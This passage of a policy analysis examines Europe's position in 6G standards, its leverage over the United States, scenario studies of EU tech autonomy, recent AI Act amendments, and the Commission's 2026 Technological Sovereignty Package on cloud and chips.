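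Rühlig and Van der Perre give three reasons to expect a single global standard. Equipment makers do not want to develop everything twice. Customers expect their phones to work abroad. And governments are too divided to force a split, since EU members disagree about Huawei and the United States works with Chinese companies on open network designs.

The commercial reasons seem stronger than the political one, because governments can change their minds quickly. Another reason for the West not to want a split, Fägersten argues, is that Huawei has so much state support that it might be the only company able to build equipment for both standards. Even with one standard, he expects 6G networks to differ between countries, because available frequencies, older networks to build on, and views of which suppliers to trust all vary.

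The 6G standard was still unfinished in 2026. In *The 6G race will define the next digital order*, a commentary published by PubAffairs Bruxelles early that year, Fägersten expected the first specifications by 2028 and networks around 2030. The major companies still appeared committed to a single standard. He put China's share of 6G-related patent applications at more than 40 percent, although an application brings no royalties unless the patent becomes part of the standard.

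Europe's slow progress with 5G could weaken its position. According to Rühlig and Van der Perre, the mid-band frequencies that give 5G much of its capacity covered only 25 percent of Europe, compared with 85 percent of North America and 95 percent of China. China also had more than 8,000 private mobile networks for factories and other sites by the end of 2022, while the EU had a few hundred at most. With so few of these networks, European companies have fewer places to try out new uses.

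According to the paper, governments are partly to blame for this. European states treat the sale of frequencies as a source of income, and it recommends that they allocate them quickly and cheaply instead. It also recommends that they coordinate frequencies across borders and fund research in line with EU programmes, as Finland does. Sweden's funding came remarkably late.

### Fägersten's stakes and his advice

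Fägersten sees five things at stake in 6G. The first is market power, since companies and countries that back a winning standard early can gain a lasting commercial lead. The second is cybersecurity. He cites a suggestion that networks could connect 500 billion devices by 2030, and each could give an attacker a way in. That number looks doubtful, because 5G was also supposed to connect vast numbers of machines and has made little progress toward doing so.

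The third is strategic vulnerability, the risk that a hostile state could shut down or manipulate a network built by its companies, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. Operators keep equipment for years, so a bad choice is hard to undo. The fourth is defence. Armies could use 6G to coordinate drones, set up secure local networks in the field and detect objects by radio. The fifth is the merging of telecoms with AI, satellites and eventually quantum computing, which would extend disputes over chips and rare earth metals to mobile networks.

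The fifth stake probably matters most for Europe's bargaining position. In 5G, Europe could lead in base stations while lagging in AI. That will be harder if AI becomes part of the base station.

Fägersten's first recommendation is that the EU see itself as a producer of networks as well as a user. It would then consider how to keep its own companies strong and what others would lose without them, as well as which foreign suppliers are safe. He proposes more staff and diplomacy for this purpose, and support for smaller firms around Ericsson and Nokia.

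He also wants the EU to implement the 5G toolbox fully and update it for 6G. Member states should agree on a common date for launching 6G, and preferably on a common approach to frequencies. He thinks competition policy should let operators and equipment makers grow larger. Larger operators might invest more, but they could also charge customers higher prices, a risk he does not discuss. He says the EU also needs test facilities, coordinated positions in 3GPP and the ITU, and instruments to protect key companies from foreign control.

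Fägersten wanted the EU to start its risk assessment of advanced connectivity immediately, but advanced connectivity was not among the four technology areas that the Commission and member states had assessed by September 2026.

### Could Europe use its leverage?

Fägersten wants the EU to use American companies' reliance on European networks as a counterweight to its own reliance on American cloud services and AI. But it is hard to see how Europe would carry out a threat. The EU could not simply refuse to license patents, because their owners have promised to license them to everyone on fair terms. Sweden and Finland could try to restrict equipment exports, but national governments issue export licences, so the two countries would have to take most of the risk on behalf of the other 25 member states.

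The damage would also fall on European companies. Ericsson and Nokia would lose sales in one of their most important markets and have less to spend on research. In 2017, Huawei could already outspend the two combined on research. European operators would have weaker suppliers to choose from, and American retaliation could hit the cloud services they use. In his 2026 commentary for PubAffairs Bruxelles, Fägersten himself warned that the EU cannot assume its ambitions and the companies' interests will stay aligned.

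Withholding network equipment would also take effect slowly. A base station keeps working after its maker stops selling new ones, and the effects of missing maintenance and upgrades would build up over months or years, whereas an American provider can suspend a cloud service in an afternoon. American mobile operators and their customers would suffer first, and the large technology companies whose behaviour Europe wants to influence would suffer only later.

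American buyers have alternatives to Ericsson and Nokia, but none could replace them quickly. Samsung makes complete networks and is based in an allied country, but it would have to expand production greatly, and operators would have to replace equipment at thousands of sites. The Commission has proposed allowing three years to remove high-risk suppliers, which gives some idea of how long such a replacement takes.

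Open RAN, a design that lets operators combine parts from different makers, could bring in American suppliers. Fägersten finds that it has succeeded as a standard, since most new systems are open to some degree, but that operators have not bought it on a significant scale. New entrants lack the volume to compete on price, and a complete system from one supplier has its own advantages. Satellites can fill gaps in coverage, but they are a poor substitute in cities because they respond more slowly and need more power or larger antennas.

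Europe therefore has leverage for several years, but it is more useful for deterring the United States than for coercing it. An American government thinking of cutting Europe off from cloud services has to consider some harm to its own networks. If Europe acted on the threat, or even made it loudly, the United States would have a strong reason to pay for Samsung's expansion or for Open RAN. American limits on chip sales had a similar effect on China.

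### Nvidia and Nokia

Fägersten also warned that the United States might again want control of one of the European suppliers, and he expected the EU to use investment screening against a takeover. Soon afterwards, in October 2025, Nokia and Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, announced that Nvidia would buy $1 billion of new Nokia shares, a stake of about 2.9 percent. Nokia would adapt its RAN software to run on Nvidia's hardware, and the two companies would work together on networks that also process AI.

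A stake of that size gives Nvidia no control over Nokia, so defences against takeovers do little to address it. The technical partnership could matter more. In 2020 the US government used its control over American technology to restrict Huawei's supply of chips, including those made by foreign companies. If Nokia's 6G base stations came to depend on Nvidia's chips, Washington could restrict Nokia's supply in a similar way, and Europe's counterweight would depend partly on American parts. Nokia could reduce this risk by keeping its software able to run on other chips. The deal also gives Nokia money and access to technology that no European company can match, and gives Nvidia a reason to want Nokia to succeed.

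## EU autonomy, partnership with the United States, and rules for cloud and AI

Nokia's deal with Nvidia looks fairly safe if Europe and the United States stay close, and much less safe if they fall out. UI's researchers have worked out what several possible futures would mean for Europe, without claiming to know which will happen. In 2023 they described four futures for critical technologies, and in 2025 they described three for 6G.

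### How the scenarios work

Fägersten and colleagues start with what they expect to stay the same or follow current trends for five to ten years. For example, they assume that the United States and China will remain the dominant powers and compete mainly by economic means. They then choose two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly and could go either way: how far EU countries integrate their policies on defence, security and critical technology, and how closely Europe coordinates these policies with the United States. Combining two possible outcomes for each gives four futures.

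| | Weak coordination with the US | Close coordination with the US |
|---|---|---|
| **More EU integration** | EU tech autonomy | EU-US partnership |
| **Less EU integration** | National tech sovereignty | Pax Atlantica |

These scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. The method helps check whether a policy would still make sense if circumstances changed, and Fägersten says his advice on 6G would strengthen Europe in all three of his later scenarios. It is less useful for preparing for surprises, because everything in the baseline stays the same in every scenario.

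### The four futures of 2023

In the EU tech autonomy scenario, a core group of countries gives the EU much more power. The Commission can veto foreign investments, and the EU aims some of its export controls at the United States. Money moves from farming and rural development to technology. The main drawback is a loss of capital and know-how, since many companies in critical technologies leave the EU to find investors. Production also becomes more expensive, and the EU compensates by loosening its economic restrictions on China, which brings the two closer.

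In the scenario of EU-US partnership, the two sides adopt similar export controls and investment screening, stop competing over subsidies and write joint standards. Europe loses some of its trade with China because it has to cut more ties than it would have chosen to on its own. China and Russia form a rival bloc, and global standards fragment.

National tech sovereignty is the bleakest of the four. Governments take powers back from the EU, then compete to subsidise the same technologies. To raise money, they approve almost any foreign investment, and the investors take the know-how home. Most countries cannot afford to develop what they need and must accept large suppliers' terms, so the authors call this sovereignty an illusion.

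In Pax Atlantica, European governments lose faith in the EU and rely on the United States, which leads through NATO and small groups of countries. The United States' partners must keep companies linked to its rivals out of their supply chains. Europe gets protection but depends more on American components and skills. A divided European market also gives the United States less leverage against China.

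In Pax Atlantica, China retaliates by ending exports of rare earth metals to the United States and its allies. In reality, China halted such exports to the United States in 2025, when transatlantic relations were poor, so this danger does not depend on a close alliance.

### The negative autonomy spiral

Fägersten and colleagues warn that EU tech autonomy could undermine itself through a "negative autonomy spiral". If EU rules push an American cloud company out of Europe's hospitals and ministries, the company earns less in Europe and has less reason to lobby Washington against a quarrel with the EU. The EU then has less influence over the United States, feels weaker and adds more protection, which reduces its influence again.

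The idea is plausible, but they give it only a few lines and no historical example. Whether it happens probably depends on the kind of policy, because foreign companies have less of a stake in Europe if they are kept out and more if Europe makes something they need. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, gives Europe influence because chipmakers elsewhere rely on it. Public money that strengthened ASML would therefore work against the spiral.

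Europe also needs less influence over the United States if it is less dependent on American technology. A hospital that can change its cloud provider is less exposed to decisions made in Washington, even if Europe has less leverage there. Still, Fratini, Pohle and colleagues (2026) share the concern, and warn in *Navigating Dependencies, Power, and Democratic Resilience in a Changing Global Order*, a brief published by the Commission, that efforts to increase sovereignty can create new vulnerabilities.

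### The three futures of 6G

The 2023 report included rivalry between the United States and China in its baseline. For 6G, Fägersten instead treated the level of technological conflict between the two countries as a third uncertainty, alongside cooperation within Europe and across the Atlantic. He developed three of the many possible combinations.

In Telco Sovereignty, EU countries cooperate closely while the conflict and transatlantic cooperation are both moderate. The EU funds research and test facilities, lets operators merge and gives the Commission legal power to enforce an updated 5G toolbox. It also offers development money to countries outside the EU that choose trusted European suppliers. A trade dispute with the United States is likely if the EU blocks an American takeover of a European equipment maker.

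In United Front, all three factors are high. The EU and the United States agree on a rollout plan and on which suppliers to trust, and Washington worries less about relying on European equipment. European suppliers also become useful to Washington because they appeal to countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia that don't want to depend fully on either superpower. American technology companies become more deeply integrated into 6G networks, which helps cooperation but would make a later break more painful.

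In Fragmented Rivalry, the conflict is intense and Europeans cannot agree how to respond. Countries make their own technology deals with the United States. Some move sensitive government communications to American satellites, which weakens the EU's own satellite plans. Operators build networks late and unevenly, and struggle to earn back their investments.

The added factor, the intensity of the conflict, determines how hard the superpowers press Europe to choose a side. Moderate conflict leaves the EU room to pursue its own interests. If the conflict is intense, the only outcomes in the brief are alliance with Washington or a divided Europe.

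This is more pessimistic than the 2023 report, in which rising tension between the United States and China helped bring EU countries together without American support. The two publications differ on whether outside pressure unites or divides Europe, and neither explains what determines the outcome. A useful addition would have been a 6G scenario in which the conflict is intense, the United States is unhelpful and the EU still holds together.

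### Who writes the digital rules

The scenarios also imply different futures for EU rules on platforms and AI. In EU-US partnership, the two sides regulate jointly and promote their approach in UN bodies and the G7. Joint rules would apply more widely than European ones, but the EU would have to compromise with the home government of the companies it most wants to regulate. In EU tech autonomy, the EU can write its own rules. In National tech sovereignty, the authors expect Europe to have only marginal power over foreign platforms. In Pax Atlantica, regulation moves largely to US-led groups.

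Unity among member states matters because platforms obey EU law to keep access to the whole European market. A platform's threat to leave one small country is much more credible than a threat to leave all 27. But a large market is not enough if the EU cannot do without the company it wants to punish. A regulator will hesitate to ban a provider that stores the records of half a country's hospitals.

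The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI) has said very little about AI rules. Neither the 2023 scenarios nor the 6G brief mentions the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. *The EU Conversations 2024* (2024) is the clearest item. It announces a session on AI that Fägersten moderated at a conference organised by UI's Latvian counterpart. The session was meant to define what EU legislation was needed to reduce the risks of AI. The announcement notes that more than sixty countries had drawn up AI strategies in five years and that differing national rules could make trade harder. The four panellists came from other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. None of this sets out a position, by UI or any of its researchers, on what the AI Act should require.

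### The AI Act and American pressure

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It became law in 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, delayed the EU AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026 as planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The amendments also reduce obligations for smaller organisations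 and extend restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

The changes mainly give companies more time to comply, rather than easing the requirements. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic.

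The United States has put more pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). But the EU still has its own AI law, and the evidence that the delay was a concession to Washington is weak. Supporters of the amendments cited simplification and European competitiveness, and many European companies also wanted the changes. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *From Rule Maker to Power Player* defends the wider omnibus initiative as a way to help industry grow and so make Europe less vulnerable to outside pressure.

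The 2023 scenarios include American protectionism and American demands for loyalty against China, but not pressure from the American government to change the EU's laws on technology.

### The Technological Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, and published two strategies, one on open-source software and one on digital technology in energy. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

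The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries about what this dependence means for confidentiality and continuity.

The US government decided to block other countries' access to Mythos, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and later partly revoked the decision. The Swedish law firm Vinge's *Tech Sovereignty Package* suggests that such measures could speed up the EU's negotiations.

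The cloud act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits in special zones. It would also sort cloud services for the public sector into four assurance levels, based on who controls the service and its supply chain, where the infrastructure is, how the provider handles data and how secure the service is. A public hospital could buy a level 1 service, for which the provider's own assessment is enough. If its government decided that the hospital's work mattered to public order, the hospital would need a service at level 2 or above, which requires an independent audit. Each government would decide this for itself, so similar hospitals in Sweden and France could face different requirements.

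The first Chips Act focused on supply. The Chips Act 2.0 would also try to create demand, for example by encouraging car, telecoms and defence companies to use European chips, and would limit permit procedures for strategic projects to 12 months. The open-source strategy promotes software that users can inspect and change, so that public bodies depend less on one vendor. The energy strategy deals with the strain data centres put on electricity grids and the use of AI to run those grids better.

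In late 2026 both laws were still proposals. The EU aims to adopt the Chips Act 2.0 in the second quarter of 2027 and the cloud act in the fourth.

### Would American companies be shut out?

Critics disagree about whether the cloud act goes too far or not far enough. European Parliament Research reports that some companies and organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. But Vinge describes a criticism from the website Tech Policy Press that American providers could qualify even for the strictest level if they ran their European business through a formally separate subsidiary and kept data, staff and infrastructure in Europe.

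The European Commission describes a narrower opening, in which a service controlled from outside the EU could qualify for level 3 if the Commission had recognised the controlling country as offering sufficient assurances. The disagreement therefore seems to be about whether a separate subsidiary with an American owner still counts as American-controlled. This detail matters most for the hospital, because a European address offers no protection if a US court can compel the parent company to act and the parent can still instruct the subsidiary.

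In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) expects the act to do more to preserve the status quo than to help European alternatives grow. One reason is that the act treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security issue. An audit can establish that a service is safe, but it does not give users another provider to switch to.

### Cost and feasibility

The best argument for the package is that it insures against a cut-off. Orders from public bodies, which are large customers, could also help European providers reach the size they need to compete. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, welcomes the cloud act as a first step towards a single European standard, which would spare providers from meeting many national ones.

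Bruegel supports digital sovereignty as a goal but objects to pursuing it through subsidies and preferences for local suppliers. According to Vinge, it expects these measures to raise prices, lower quality, disadvantage smaller countries and provoke retaliation. It prefers stronger competition within the single market and structural reforms. The European Commission, which wants the law, replies that public authorities will recover their costs through cheaper IT systems and faster procurement, and companies through more predictable rules. Most of these benefits have yet to be demonstrated.

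A better reply is that the price of a cloud service doesn't reflect the harm a customer would suffer if the service were cut off. That harm would be serious for a hospital but minor for a museum's website, so the argument supports strict rules for a few sensitive services much more strongly than it supports a broad preference for European suppliers.

The package's headline figures are €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large AI computing centres, and €2 billion for open source, which total €422 billion if they do not overlap. Much of this money is not yet available. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that the figures are mostly targets for how much investment to mobilise. In an analysis for SIEPS, Jarlebring puts the proposed EU money for digital leadership at about €70 billion and expects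 member states to add a similar amount, which together would cover about a third of the total. Private investors would have to supply most of the rest, and the first Chips Act shows how uncertain it is that they will.

Even the full sum would not let Europe catch up everywhere. Jarlebring mentions a single $1 trillion agreement for Nvidia to supply Amazon with chips. He considers full sovereignty unrealistic because of American companies' advantages of scale, and recommends building on Europe's existing strengths. In *European Tech Sovereignty and the Security Risks of Decoupling*, Chmura warns that a rapid exit from American software and cloud services could leave European armed forces, which rely on them, less capable in the short term.

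Defenders can reply, mostly correctly, that the package does not demand a rapid exit, and that Europe needs alternatives that are good enough for sensitive uses, not a rival to Amazon. But an alternative in one layer can still depend on foreign suppliers in another. Nvidia reportedly has 80–90 percent of the market for AI chips, so a European cloud company would probably still have to buy from it. The United States could also retaliate long before the alternatives were ready. Jarlebring thinks elected politicians will have to decide how much sovereignty is worth paying for, and whether they can withstand the American reaction.

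### How far Europe has integrated

By December 2026, weak coordination with Washington had made the EU-US partnership and Pax Atlantica scenarios look distant. The Commission's proposals point towards the EU tech autonomy scenario, but national governments have kept more power than it assumes. They will have the final say on foreign takeovers under the screening law that applies from 2028, and they removed from the draft Cybersecurity Act the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. The scenarios extend as far as 2033, so this could still change.

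In the UI defence brief *Why the New Defence Boom in the EU…*, Čekal (2025) helps explain why integration is uneven by identifying three obstacles to a European defence union. Member states disagree about threats, with Poland and the Baltic countries far more worried about Russia than Hungary was. The EU treaties rule out legislation on foreign and security policy and do not let the EU budget pay for military operations. The EU also has no military headquarters that could command a common army.

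Čekal expects the EU to become a stronger security actor anyway, through its market rules and its money. In March 2025 the Commission proposed borrowing €150 billion to lend to groups of at least two member states that buy weapons together. The cloud act similarly has its legal basis in the EU's power to regulate the internal market and support industry.

This suggests a problem with the 2023 scenarios, which measure integration in defence, security and technology on a single axis, as if all three would increase or decrease together. If Čekal is right, the EU could integrate a good deal in cloud services and chips while its armies remain national. Autonomy in technology would then be much more likely than autonomy in defence.

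In both sets of scenarios, Europe's external ties also consist almost entirely of its relationship with the United States. Bômont and von der Brelie (2026), in *Autonomy through partnerships*, argue that Europe's digital autonomy depends on trusted international partners as well as on its own capabilities. The Commission discussed its cloud plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom before publishing them. Under the draft act, it could recognise providers from those countries for level 3 but not American ones. None of the seven scenarios covers this possibility, in which the EU would rely on partners other than the United States.
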